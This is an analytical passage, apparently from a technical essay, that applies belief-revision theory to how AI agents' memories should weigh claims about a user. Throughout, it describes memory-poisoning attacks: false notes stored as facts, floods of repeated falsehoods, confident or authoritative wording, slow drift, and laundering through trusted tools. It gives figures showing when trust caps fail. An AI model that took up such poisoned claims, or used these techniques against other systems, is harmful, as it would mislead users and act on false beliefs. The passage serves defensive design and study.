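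Claim B works differently because the agent has contrary beliefs. Suppose the agent's information comes from Mara's sister, and it believes that if her sister says Mara lives in Lisbon, then she does. Combined with "Mara lives in Oslo" and "Mara has only one home", this implies that the sister won't say Mara lives in Lisbon. Then the sister sends an email saying exactly that. The agent can't deny that she wrote it, so it has to give up its trust in her on this point, its belief about Oslo, or its belief that Mara has one home. Because it could give up any of these, Success no longer requires it to believe that Mara lives in Lisbon.

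The attributed form also keeps information that revising by p loses. Under the AGM postulates, revising by something the agent already believes changes nothing. If an agent has accepted the allergy from the doctor's letter and a skin test then confirms it, revising by p would not record the test in K. "The skin test indicates p" is a new sentence, so the agent can add it.

A statement can also be informative whether or not it is true. In Friedman and Halpern's example, a trekker in Nepal hears that it is raining in Boston, which suggests that cable television is available in Nepal. A mention of Mara's allergies on an unrelated web page likewise shows that somebody has been writing about her medical history.

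When memory systems store a note, they often lose the record of who said it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested Mem0 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracting the facts. An attacker sent one ordinary-looking note about access rights, and in all ten runs the system stored "admin" as a fact about someone's clearance. The paper also gives a prompt that tells the model to keep phrases such as "a user mentioned" and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact.

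Attributing p to "a doctor's letter" assumes that a doctor wrote the letter. The agent can be surer, for example, that a PDF attached to an email from this address contains the sentence p, because the surrounding software can record that without relying on the model's reading of the letterhead.

### Observations that may be wrong

Trust in a document usually comes in degrees, which the all-or-nothing conditional "if e, then c" can't express. In their 1998 paper, Boutilier and colleagues keep the distinction between observing p and p being true, but replace the conditional with a ranking. Each possibility is ranked by how surprising it would be, with 0 for the least surprising, and the agent believes whatever is true in every possibility ranked 0. When the agent reads a statement, it adds to each possibility's rank a number for how surprising it would be to find that statement if the possibility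 were true. It then subtracts the same amount from every rank so that the lowest is 0 again. This roughly corresponds to Bayes' rule, with addition in place of multiplication.

Suppose Oslo starts at 0 and Lisbon at 2. A message giving Mara's city as Lisbon would be unsurprising (0) if she lived there and mildly surprising (1) if she lived in Oslo.

| Messages saying "Lisbon" | Rank of Oslo | Rank of Lisbon | What the agent believes |
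|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Oslo |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Oslo |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Lisbon |

After the first message, the agent still believes Oslo, so Success fails. But the message has made Lisbon less surprising. The calculation assumes the messages are independent, so it would wrongly count three copies of one email as three reports.

An observation may also support a conclusion that differs from its literal content. In one of the paper's examples, a market researcher surveys someone whose salary is probably 30,000, 40,000 or 50,000. Most respondents exaggerate, either by 20,000 every time or by 10,000 in the first survey and 10,000 more in each later one. The person reports 60,000 and then 70,000, and the researcher concludes that the salary is 50,000, which the person never reported. Similarly, a supplier's email about Mara's wishes may be good evidence only of what the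 supplier wants.

Boutilier and colleagues call a source *credible* if its statement that p is always less surprising when p is true than when p is false. They prove that enough repetitions from a credible source will convince the agent of p, unless the agent's other observations have permanently ruled p out, and that a single statement is enough if the agent doesn't already believe p is false. The problem with Vacuity therefore recurs when the agent ranks "allergic" and "not allergic" both at 0, because any credible source can then settle the question with one sentence, however slight its credibility.

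The agent can prevent this in two ways. It can start with a view, for example by ranking the allergy at 1 because most people don't have it. A source whose statements would have a surprise of 1 if false then leaves it undecided, while a doctor's letter that would have a surprise of 2 if false convinces it. Or the agent can treat some channels as not credible at all, so that a statement from them is equally surprising whether it is true or false, and no number of copies changes the ranks.

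The Success postulate, which requires accepting the newest claim, holds in full again if observations can't be false. That condition is almost true when the observation is "D says p", at least if software records the text, but applying it to p itself would mean assuming that nobody ever writes anything false about Mara.

### Where trust in the document comes from

This may seem to move the problem instead of solving it. The agent now has to ask whether to believe that D is right about p, instead of whether to believe p, and an attacker can try to manipulate that belief.

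The objection is correct but incomplete, and experiments on shared memory by Li and colleagues show how much it matters. One rule they tested accepted a claim only if it came with new support from a source labelled authoritative and nothing contradicted it. Under this rule, false beliefs reached the final answers in 6% to 9% of tests, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that let the model answer. But the rule worked only when the labels were right. When a reworded copy of a false claim was labelled as coming from an official register instead of web text, the model adopted it in 70% of tests, up from zero.

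The attributed form does make one kind of attack harder. If a page claims to be a trusted source, the agent learns only that the page contains that claim, and would need a separate reason to believe it. Such reasons must ultimately rest on facts outside the documents, such as which account sent a message or whether Mara typed the words herself. Even these facts can mislead, as with the summary buttons that Microsoft found. But there are far fewer channels than claims, and designers can test a belief about a channel before anyone's invoices depend on it, which they can't do for every sentence that might turn up about Mara.

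A source can be reliable on one subject and not on another, so the agent may need to trust some sentences in a document more than others. A clinic's letter may be right about Mara's penicillin allergy but wrong about her address, if she has moved since giving it to the clinic.

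## How can an agent accept part of a document and refuse the rest?

Suppose a letter from Mara's clinic says she is allergic to penicillin and lives in Lisbon, but her agent believes she lives in Oslo. The agent may have good reason to believe the clinic about the allergy but not about the address. Under the standard theory of belief revision, if the agent revises its beliefs to take in the whole letter, it must believe everything in it. Several later theories let an agent refuse some or all of what it reads.

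Fermé and Hansson (1999), in *Selective revision*, let the agent accept part of a claim. In their example, which Garapa (2022) retells, a parent comes home and hears from the youngest daughter that a dinosaur broke her grandmother's vase. The parent will probably believe that the vase is broken and reject the dinosaur. Fermé and Hansson write this as

K ∘ p = K ∗ f(p)

Here K is the agent's belief set, ∗ is ordinary revision, and f picks out the credible part of p. The agent replaces p with f(p) and then revises as usual. Normally f(p) has to follow from p, so that the agent doesn't accept anything that wasn't in the document. For the clinic's letter, f would reduce "Mara is allergic to penicillin and lives in Lisbon" to "Mara is allergic to penicillin".

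The theory sets conditions on f, the function that selects the credible part of p, but doesn't explain how to find that part. Under one of Fermé and Hansson's conditions, f(p) must be the whole of p if p doesn't contradict the agent's beliefs, so a parent with no opinion about dinosaurs would have to accept the entire story. This condition is awkward for an agent that reads strangers' documents.

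Garapa adds that the parent should fully accept the sentence "my daughter just told me that a dinosaur broke the vase". An agent can likewise fully accept "the letter says p". Selective revision then describes how the agent later works out what to conclude about Mara.

### Taking a claim whole or not at all

*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) uses a simpler rule. If a claim is credible, the agent revises its beliefs in the ordinary way to include it, and if not, the agent keeps exactly the beliefs it had. In an example from *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* (Booth, Fermé and colleagues, 2012), a listener believes Agathe, who says she is having lunch with her father, but ignores Bruno, who says he is having lunch with Queen Elizabeth II.

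The agent judges claims against a set of *credible worlds*. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, and the credible ones are those the agent takes seriously. When the agent reads a claim, it looks for credible worlds in which the claim is true. If it finds any, it believes whatever is true in all the most plausible of them. If it finds none, it keeps its existing beliefs.

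Booth and colleagues list six conditions on how an agent's beliefs may change, without referring to credible worlds. They prove that any rule meeting all six behaves as if the agent had chosen a set of credible worlds and ranked them by plausibility, and that any such set and ranking produce a rule that meets the six conditions. Hansson and colleagues show that core beliefs can be used instead of credible worlds, with a claim counting as credible as long as it doesn't contradict the core beliefs. Designers can therefore specify either which possibilities the agent takes seriously or which beliefs it protects, whichever they find easier.

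We can apply such a rule to three questions about Mara: whether she lives in Oslo or Lisbon, whether she is allergic to penicillin, and whether she wants one supplier's invoices paid without being asked. Each of the eight possible combinations of answers is a world. The agent believes that Mara lives in Oslo but has no view on the other two questions, which leaves four worlds open. Booth and colleagues require the agent to treat all four as credible. The table shows the most suspicious agent they allow, which treats no other worlds as credible.

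| What the document says | Credible worlds in which it is true | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mara is allergic to penicillin | 2 | Accepts it |
| B. Mara lives in Lisbon | 0 | Refuses it |
| C. Mara wants the invoices paid without being asked | 2 | Accepts it |
| A and B together | 0 | Refuses both |
| A and C together | 1 | Accepts both |

The agent rejects the clinic's whole letter because of the address, so it misses the allergy. It could avoid this by splitting the letter into sentences and judging each one separately. Splitting doesn't help with the invoices, because even at its most suspicious the agent rejects only claims that contradict what it believes, and claim C doesn't.

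This happens because of Vacuity, which requires an agent to add any claim that doesn't contradict its beliefs. The more general rules of Hansson and colleagues don't have to satisfy Vacuity, so a designer could declare claim C not credible. But the set of credible claims is the same for every speaker, so the agent would then refuse to believe Mara herself if she typed that she wanted the invoices paid automatically.

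### When more detail makes a claim credible

Another of the six conditions, *success monotonicity*, requires an agent that would accept a claim to also accept anything that follows from it. An agent that would believe a document saying "Mara lives in Lisbon and has signed a lease there" must also believe one that says only "Mara lives in Lisbon". The condition always holds with credible worlds, because the shorter claim is true in every world where the longer one is true.

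Schwind argues in *Context-Based Belief Revision* that success monotonicity is too strict. For example, Alice worked from home yesterday and believes that her colleague Bob had lunch with other colleagues in their institute's cafeteria. Someone tells her that Bob had lunch with the prime minister, and she doesn't believe it. Then she hears that the prime minister visited the institute that day. She now finds the visit and the lunch credible together, although she didn't find the lunch credible alone. Success monotonicity rules this out because the lunch follows from the combined story, so it would have to be credible alone too.

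The condition is especially restrictive when someone tells an agent that a belief is wrong without saying what is true instead. Suppose Mara's agent refuses an anonymous message that says she doesn't live in Oslo. The agent must then also refuse any claim that she lives somewhere else, since that would imply she doesn't live in Oslo, even if the claim comes with a lease, a removal firm's receipt and a forwarding address.

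Alice can reasonably believe a colleague who mentions both the lunch and the prime minister's visit, yet doubt one who mentions only the lunch. The first colleague gives her different evidence, including a claim she can easily check. A whole story can't be more probable than one of its parts, but that rule applies only when both are judged on the same evidence.

Schwind's context-based revision drops success monotonicity. In one simple version, the designer specifies which situations are credible and what context a claim must include if it contradicts the agent's current beliefs. The agent accepts any claim that fits those beliefs, but accepts a contradictory one only if it is compatible with a credible situation and implies the required context. If the required context is that Mara lives in Lisbon and has signed a lease there, the agent refuses "Mara lives in Lisbon" but accepts "Mara lives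 in Lisbon and has signed a lease there".

Extra detail can also make a story less credible. Under Schwind's rules, if Alice can't believe that Bob had both lunch and dinner with the prime minister, adding more detail can't make that version credible to her.

An attacker can write a sentence about a lease as easily as Mara's sister can. Credibility-limited revision offers some protection. Booth and colleagues prove that if a report would lead the agent to believe a claim, the agent would also have accepted that claim on its own. An attacker therefore gains nothing by embellishing a false address. Schwind gives up this guarantee so that the agent can accept a well-supported correction, but the agent can then also accept a well-told lie. Detail, like confident wording, is evidence for a claim only if honest writers include it more often than attackers do. A lease that Mara signed through her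 own account is much harder to fake than a sentence about one.

An agent can use context and still keep success monotonicity, because the worlds it finds credible can change as its beliefs change. If Alice first reads about the prime minister's visit in the news, she can find the lunch credible when a colleague later mentions it. Likewise, if Mara's agent first learns of the lease from her account, it can find her move credible when it later reads about it.

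But this can also go wrong, because Schwind's rules and those of Booth and colleagues both keep Vacuity. An attacker can first write that Mara has signed a lease in Lisbon, which contradicts nothing the agent believes, so the agent accepts it. If the attacker writes a week later that she lives there, the lease may give the agent the context it needs to believe the false address. Schwind suggests that a future version could require context for new claims as well as contradictory ones, but doesn't develop the idea.

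### Believing a source only on what it knows

None of these rules depends on who made the claim. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) starts with a patient who sees a doctor about difficulty breathing. The doctor diagnoses a viral infection and adds that the jewel in the patient's necklace is not a diamond. The patient should probably believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel, even though both came from the same person at the same time.

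Hunter represents a source by grouping together the possible worlds that the agent doesn't trust the source to tell apart. When the source describes one world, the agent treats this as evidence for every world in that world's group, then revises its beliefs in the ordinary way. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) shows that this is a form of selective revision in which the groups determine the function f.

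Suppose a doctor's letter says that Mara is allergic to penicillin and wants the practice's invoices paid without being asked. These two questions give four worlds:

| | Pay without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic | World 1 | World 2 |
| Not allergic | World 3 | World 4 |

The letter describes world 1. The agent trusts the doctor on whether Mara is allergic to penicillin (the rows) but not on whether she wants to approve each invoice (the columns), so it treats the letter as equal evidence for worlds 1 and 2. Mara is allergic in both, so the agent accepts that she is allergic and keeps any view it had about the invoices.

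The next table compares the results of applying each rule to this letter, under the assumption that if the agent already believes Mara wants to approve each invoice, it doesn't find the contrary claim credible.

| Rule | Agent has no view about the invoices | Agent believes Mara wants to approve each one |
|---|---|---|
| Standard revision | Accepts both claims | Accepts both claims |
| Selective revision, with Fermé and Hansson's condition | Accepts both claims | Can accept only the allergy |
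| Credibility-limited revision | Accepts both claims | Refuses both claims |
| Context-based revision | Accepts both claims | Refuses both unless the letter includes the required context |
| Revision limited by expertise | Accepts only the allergy | Accepts only the allergy |

When the agent has no view about the invoices, only the rule based on expertise stops the agent from accepting the payment claim. Booth and Hunter reject Fermé and Hansson's condition for this reason. In their view, an agent shouldn't accept a claim from a source it doesn't trust just because the claim is consistent with the agent's existing beliefs.

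The agent may reject a true claim this way, since Mara could have told the practice how she wants its invoices handled. But if the agent accepted the practice's account of her wishes, it would have to trust a statement that benefits the practice.

Expertise can be narrower than a whole subject. In Hunter's example, a doctor may be an expert on lung infections in factory workers but not in people working on a space shuttle. Similarly, an agent could trust a clinic about which address the clinic has on file but not about whether Mara still lives there.

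However, the groups can't fully represent a source's motives. If the agent believes a source that says a claim is true, it must also believe that source when it says the claim is false. This makes sense for a doctor who has tested for an allergy, but less so for a supplier. A supplier who says that Mara does *not* want its invoices paid automatically is speaking against its own interest, so that statement deserves more trust than the opposite one.

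Hunter uses degrees of trust to handle disagreements between experts. In Hunter's example, a patient trusts a general practitioner and a specialist equally about ear infections, but trusts the specialist more about skin cancer. When their reports conflict, the patient raises the required level of trust until the remaining reports no longer do. If the doctors disagree about skin cancer, the patient discards the general practitioner's opinion first and believes the specialist. If they disagree about an ear infection, the patient discards both opinions at once and keeps the earlier belief. A hundred copies of the general practitioner's report would make no difference, though they would outweigh the specialist's report under a rule that counts documents.

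### How a source can gain by saying more

Even if an agent trusts sources according to their expertise, a source can still get a claim accepted by adding to it. Booth and Hunter describe a lamp that needs two batteries and is bright if both work, dim if one works and dark if neither does. You supply one battery, which you believe works, and an adversary supplies the other. The adversary tests the lamp in private and reports, "My battery works." You shouldn't believe this, because the adversary may have seen a dim light and assumed that your battery was the dead one.

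If the adversary reports that *both* batteries work, you do believe it, because you trust the adversary to tell a bright lamp from a dim one. An adversary who wants you to believe that the second battery works therefore does better to report that both work than to report only that the second does. Success monotonicity fails here too, although nobody set out to drop it. Booth and Hunter consider this neither surprising nor undesirable, since trusting someone to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it.

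That is reasonable for an honest source, but a lying adversary can report a bright lamp without testing it. Hunter points out that expertise and honesty need different treatment. If an agent suspects a sender of lying, it has little reason to believe any part of the message. For example, an agent that assigns expertise by letterhead will reject what a forged doctor's letter says about invoices but believe its false claim about an allergy. The agent has to establish who sent the letter before it considers what that sender knows.

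### Learning who the experts are

So far, the agent has known in advance what each source is an expert on. In *Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022), the agent can infer this from the reports. In their example, Dr A says that patient 2 has a condition, and Dr B says that patient 2 does not. These two reports alone don't show which doctor is right. But Dr A also said that patient 1 did not have the condition, and a reliable blood test has found that patient 1 does. The agent now has reason to doubt Dr A on this condition and can believe Dr B about patient 2.

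The argument makes the strong assumptions that all sources are honest, that they make mistakes only outside their expertise, that a source's expertise is the same in every case, and that one source, here the blood test, is completely reliable. It follows that two doctors who contradict each other about a patient can't both be experts on the condition, and that a doctor who contradicts the blood test isn't an expert on the condition. The order of the reports makes no difference.

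These assumptions don't settle what the agent should do with the rest of a report that is partly wrong. Suppose Mara types that she lives in Oslo, the agent treats this as completely reliable, and the clinic's letter says that she lives in Lisbon and is allergic to penicillin. The clinic is therefore not an expert on where she lives. Singleton and Booth offer several ways of continuing from there:

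- A cautious rule draws no conclusion about the allergy.
- A rule that trusts each source on as many basic facts as possible accepts the allergy and refuses the address.
- A rule that credits each source with as many distinctions as possible, whether or not they correspond to basic facts, doesn't accept the allergy.

The last rule leaves the allergy open because the clinic could have made its mistake in two ways. It may have an old address for Mara, or it may have confused her with an allergic patient who lives in Lisbon, in which case the letter is wrong about both her address and the allergy. An agent that accepts part of a document therefore has to consider whether the part it refuses casts doubt on the rest. Someone else's date of birth would cast serious doubt on an allergy record, while an old address would cast little.

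Another of their rules assumes that sources tend to report on what they know about, which is risky for an agent that reads email. The rule adds a one-point penalty for each report that a source makes outside its expertise. Suppose Dr A and Dr B disagree about whether patient 1 has a condition, there is no blood test, and Dr A also says that patient 2 has the condition. If this is the only condition considered, treating Dr A as the expert adds 1 point, for Dr B's report, while treating Dr B as the expert adds 2, for Dr A's two reports. The lower penalty favors Dr A, so an agent following the rule would believe Dr A about both patients, although nobody has confirmed either diagnosis. A sender could gain authority over Mara's affairs in the same way, by making many claims that nobody checks.

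If a single result from a completely reliable blood test contradicts Dr A about patient 1, Dr A isn't an expert on the condition, and no number of further diagnoses can change that. An agent can use what Mara says in nearly the same way to check claims about where she lives and what she wants, but not claims about her allergy.

A company that runs agents for many people could use the same method, as far as users' privacy allows, by treating each user as a separate case. If a people-search website gives the wrong city for one user who has confirmed her address, every agent has a reason to doubt the city it gives for Mara. But agents that applied the theory literally would stop trusting the site about cities after one mistake in ten thousand, because the theory has no degrees of expertise. Singleton and Booth leave degrees of expertise to future work, but an agent would need them because even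 a good clinic sometimes gets an address wrong.

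## Which beliefs about the user should be hardest to overturn?

When Mara and her clinic contradict each other, an agent that trusts both has to give up a belief. Which one depends on *entrenchment*, the ranking of its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up.

Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed the idea, wanted the ranking to reflect how much each belief helps to explain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who must give up either a law of nature or a single fact should generally keep the law. Explanatory power is a poor guide for Mara's agent, though, because a belief can be very useful without being more likely to be true. The agent's beliefs about her time zone, plumber and gym all depend on its belief that she lives in Oslo, but that doesn't make it more likely that she lives there.

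### Five conditions on a ranking

Write p ≤ q for "q is at least as entrenched as p", and p < q for "q is more entrenched than p". The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and K is again the agent's belief set. Gärdenfors's five postulates are:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | The ranking never goes round in a circle |
| Dominance | If q follows from p, then p ≤ q | A belief ranks no higher than anything that follows from it |
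| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q) | "p and q" ranks at least as high as one of its parts |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | The sentences at the bottom are those the agent doesn't believe |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths are at the top |

By dominance, the agent's belief that Mara lives in Oslo can't be harder to give up than its belief that she lives in Norway. If it stops believing that she lives in Norway, it must also stop believing that she lives in Oslo.

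The ranking determines what survives when the agent gives up p (a contraction, written K ÷ p). Unless p is a logical truth, the agent keeps another belief q exactly when

p < (p ∨ q)

If p turns out to be false, "p or q" still implies q. The agent therefore keeps q if it holds "p or q" more firmly than it held p.

### From source tiers to a ranking

A source tier is a level of trust that designers give to a channel in advance, whatever the text on it says. Suppose they choose five, with 5 the hardest to overturn:

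| Tier | Where the belief comes from |
|---|---|
| 5 | The software's own records, such as the fact that an email contains a certain sentence |
| 4 | What Mara types about her own life |
| 3 | Her clinic's verified account, on medical matters |
| 2 | Emails from other people she knows |
| 1 | Anonymous web pages |

The agent can extend these tiers to everything it believes by looking at its arguments. An argument for p is a set of stored beliefs from which p follows, and it is as strong as its weakest premise. The rank of p is the strength of its best argument:

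rank(p) = the highest value, over all arguments for p, of the lowest tier among the premises

A sentence with no argument gets 0, and logical truths, which need no premises, rank above every tier.

Suppose an email from Mara's dentist says that she can walk there from home. The agent's record that the email says this has tier 5. To conclude that Mara can walk there, the agent also needs the premise that the email is right on this point, which has tier 2. The conclusion therefore has rank 2. A source's tier is thus how entrenched the agent's trust in it is. Ten more emails like this one would leave the rank at 2, because a conclusion's rank depends only on the best argument for it. If Mara typed that she walks to her dentist, the rank would rise to 4.

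This ranking satisfies all five postulates as long as the stored beliefs don't contradict each other. Transitivity holds because ranks are numbers. Any argument for p is also an argument for whatever follows from p, so Dominance holds. Combining the best arguments for p and for q gives an argument for "p and q" that is as strong as the weaker of the two, so Conjunctiveness holds. Only sentences without an argument have rank 0, as Minimality requires. No stored belief has a tier as high as a logical truth's, as Maximality requires.

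### Giving up one of two beliefs

Suppose the agent now finds that the dentist's only practice is in Bergen, on the other side of Norway. The agent believes that Mara lives in Oslo (o) because she said so, and it inferred from the email that she can walk to her dentist (w). It can't keep both beliefs, so it has to give up their conjunction, o ∧ w. The conjunction has rank 2, the lower of the two beliefs' ranks (4 and 2), so the agent keeps a belief q only if "(o ∧ w) or q" has a rank above 2.

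| Belief q | Rank of q | Rank of "(o ∧ w) or q" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara lives in Oslo (o) | 4 | 4 | Kept |
| Mara can walk to her dentist (w) | 2 | 2 | Given up |
| The dentist's email says that she can walk there | 5 | 5 | Kept |
| Mara's conference hotel is the Grand (from an organiser's email) | 2 | 2 | Given up |

The two beliefs conflict, and the agent correctly drops only the inferred one. It still knows what the email said but no longer trusts the email on this point.

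The last row is a problem, because the hotel has nothing to do with the dentist. With so few tiers, one mistaken email makes the agent give up everything else it learned from ordinary email. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises a related method of contraction for the same kind of fault. In its example, a scholar who stops believing that her car is in front of the house shouldn't also have to give up her belief that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*.

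The agent can avoid this by working on its stored notes instead of on everything that follows from them. In *kernel contraction*, it finds every minimal set of notes that implies the sentence it must give up, and removes at least one note from each set. Here the only such set consists of Mara's address, the record of the dentist's email and the premise that the email is right. If the agent always removes the note with the lowest tier, it gives up only its trust in that email on this point. The hotel isn't in that set, so the agent keeps it.

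When a new claim contradicts the agent's beliefs, standard revision accepts the claim whatever its source and uses the ranking only to choose which old beliefs to drop. In *semi-revision*, the ranking can also protect old beliefs, because the agent accepts the claim only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs that contradict it. With source tiers, the best argument for the claim must outrank the best argument against it. If they rank equally, the agent can store both claims as reports and believe neither. The exception is when Mara makes two conflicting statements about something that can change, in which case the agent should normally believe the newer one.

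Tiers also help with a gap in the standard theory of belief revision, which Huber (2014) illustrates in *Belief Revision I*. Sophia believes that weather forecasts are always reliable, and she hears one that predicts rain on Tuesday and Wednesday. Tuesday is sunny, so either she misheard the forecast or forecasts aren't always reliable. Her ranking of beliefs can't settle which, because it dates from before she heard this forecast and doesn't cover it. The theory has rules for changing her beliefs but not for changing the ranking. One solution is for new information to arrive with its own rank, which a note has if it comes labeled with its source tier.

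### Six rankings and four tests

The five postulates don't specify what a ranking should be based on. The same construction would still satisfy all five if designers ranked notes by date, newest highest, instead of by tier. To choose between rankings, we have to compare how they handle the different ways a belief about Mara might be challenged. The table shows how six rankings handle falsehoods repeated many times, a falsehood in authoritative language, a slow drift away from the truth, and a true correction from a source with little authority.

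| What ranks highest | Flood | Authoritative phrasing | Slow drift | True correction from a humble source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest statement | Fails after one message | Fails, whatever the wording | Fails | Passes, until the next message |
| The most frequent statement | Fails once the false copies are a majority | Passes | Passes, unless the steps repeat | Fails until others repeat it |
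| The most confidently worded statement | Fails if the copies sound confident | Fails | Fails if the steps sound confident | Fails if it sounds unsure |
| The statement that best fits other beliefs | Passes, unless the copies add supporting detail | Passes | Fails | Fails if much depends on the old belief |
| The statement from the highest source tier | Passes if the channel's tier is low | Passes | Passes if the steps come from low tiers | Fails |
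| The user's own statement | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless her own statements drift | Fails until she confirms it |

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested these rules on 60 short scenarios. In each one, the memory received a series of statements about one fact, some of them false, and had to give the current value. Keeping the newest statement was right every time when the fact had recently changed, but only 42% of the time when the fact was stable and false statements interrupted. Keeping the most frequent statement was right 0% of the time after a recent change and 100% of the time for a stable fact. Either rule can therefore look excellent on a test that contains only one of these situations. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports that the memory system Hindsight also keeps the newest note when notes conflict.

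A third method weighted each statement by how confidently its author had worded it. It was right in all the scenarios where the true statement was the confident one, but never when the true statement was hesitant and the false one confident. People who know something often do sound surer of it, so the method has some merit in ordinary conversation. But anyone who has noticed how it works can defeat it by wording a false statement confidently.

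A language model's own ranking of sources may be too easy to manipulate for designers to rely on. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, each fact attributed to an invented source. Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Every model's preferences were transitive, as an entrenchment ranking has to be. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced this bias by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences, but repetition still had some influence. The models also relied on the source's name as it appeared in the text, which an attacker can fake.

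Slow drift is harder to notice because no single step looks wrong. Suppose Mara says that she spends at most 100 euros a night on hotels. A booking site's emails then describe her usual budget as 110 euros, then 121, rising 10% each time. If the agent accepts any figure close to the last one it recorded, it will put her budget at 259 euros after ten emails. If it instead trusts Mara's word over the site's, it will compare every email with her 100 euros and reject even the first.

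Mara's own statements can drift too, sometimes because of the agent. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes a user who changes her mind because of evidence from one who changes it because the model keeps nudging her. It tested seven models on 2,400 conversation histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. Models that personalised strongly were bad at resisting drift, while models that kept to the facts missed real changes of mind. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but any rule that makes earlier statements hard to overturn will face some version of this trade-off. It would help to record whether Mara volunteered a preference or merely agreed to the agent's suggestion. If a false note makes the agent keep recommending one hotel chain and she eventually replies "fine", her reply is weak evidence that she prefers the chain.

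### Fifty false statements against four true ones

Singh also simulated a flood of false observations. Four trusted observations first established a belief, and an attacker then sent between 1 and 50 false ones through a channel that Singh had given a trust level of 0.2 out of 1. The table shows how often the attacker changed the belief, over 400 trials for each figure.

| Memory strategy | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
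|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the majority view | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust confident wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cap trust by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last strategy gives each statement a reliability of

r = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

Wording can therefore lower a statement's reliability but never raise it above the level of its channel. This cap matters because a model that scored reliability from wording gave an average of 0.96 to falsehoods such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and 0.25 to hesitant ones. Singh both wrote the confident falsehoods and built the system that scored them, so the result shows that an attacker can exploit such a score, but not how often attacks would succeed against other products. The attack succeeded every time when Singh removed the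 difference in trust between channels, so the protection came from the trust tiers rather than from the use of probabilities.

The protection held at any volume for channels with trust up to 0.5, and failed above about 0.55. The update rule explains why. It gives the stated value a likelihood of r and shares the remaining 1 − r among the alternatives. If the only candidates are Oslo and Lisbon, a statement multiplies the odds of the city it names by

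r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the odds multiplier, r/(1 − r), is 1, so the statement has no effect. Above 0.5, every copy helps the attacker. Suppose the agent starts with no view and rates each of four trusted statements at 0.9. The odds for Oslo over Lisbon are then 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. An attacker needs 44 messages to make Lisbon more probable on a channel rated 0.55, and only 22 on one rated 0.6. An attacker who can send thousands of messages could succeed at a rating even closer to 0.5, so 0.55 isn't a safe limit against them.

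If a channel is rated below 0.5, the rule counts each statement against the city it names. On a channel rated 0.2, every message that says "Lisbon" divides Lisbon's odds by four. An attacker could therefore send messages that say "Oslo", and by this arithmetic seven of them would convince the agent that Mara lives in Lisbon. Singh didn't test such an attack. The break-even point is 1/n for n candidate cities, so an attacker might lower it by mentioning a few other cities first. It would be safer if a channel that anyone can write to had no effect on the odds.

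Singh acknowledges the limits of these results. The tests were synthetic, and Singh assigned each channel's tier by hand, so they don't show that a real system could assign tiers correctly. The defence also failed completely when the falsehood came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) also describes this form of laundering.

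### What a low tier does to the truth

A cap that stops false statements on a channel also stops true ones. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with trust 0.3, average accuracy on the conflicting-statement scenarios fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% where conflicts were sparse and 21% where there were many false statements. If Mara's new neighbour writes from an unknown address that her parcels are piling up in Lisbon, an agent with this defence will keep sending them to Oslo.

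*Utility Under Attack* shows how much worse this can get when the tier affects which notes the agent retrieves. The experiment used 120 questions about users' past conversations, such as how many Spotify playlists someone has, and added three false memories for each. The false memories made up 1.2% of the memory, contained no instructions, and were not optimised. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

The memory system's defence was to score each note by a weighted sum that included its similarity to the question and the trust level of its channel. With similarity weighted at w and trust at v, and a gap of 0.7 between the two trust levels in the test, a false note could overcome its low trust if it was more similar to the question by at least

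0.7v / w

At the system's original settings (v = 0.15, w = 0.60), this margin was 0.175. The false notes imitated the questions and were 0.32 more similar to them than the true notes were, so the defence had almost no effect, and accuracy was 32%. With v = 0.35 and w = 0.45, the margin rose to 0.544 and accuracy to 48%.

In another test, though, there were no false memories, and the notes that held the answers came from the untrusted channel. Accuracy was 86% without the defence but 4% with the new settings, because the system didn't retrieve any of those notes for any question. In nearly all of these cases, the model at least responded that it didn't know.

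An entrenchment ranking matters only when beliefs conflict, so the agent should use a tier to choose between conflicting claims, not to decide which claims it sees. The weighted score instead makes a note from an untrusted channel compete with every trusted note on a similar topic, even when they don't disagree. The only record of Mara's hotel could lose its place to five trusted notes about other hotels. *Utility Under Attack* proposes limiting the share of retrieved notes that may come from untrusted channels, but doesn't implement or test this.

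The same distinction suggests that the neighbour's message, which ranks too low to change the agent's belief about Oslo, can still prompt the agent to ask Mara before it sends the next parcel. She would then have to answer only one question, however many such messages arrived.

### A memory built on the AGM postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes a memory system called Kumiho that directly applies the standard theory of belief revision. Kumiho stores each belief as a series of versions, never deletes a version, and marks the current one with a movable label. To revise a belief, it adds a new version and moves the label to it. Park argues that this satisfies the basic revision postulates, and the system passed all 49 automated tests of its formal properties.

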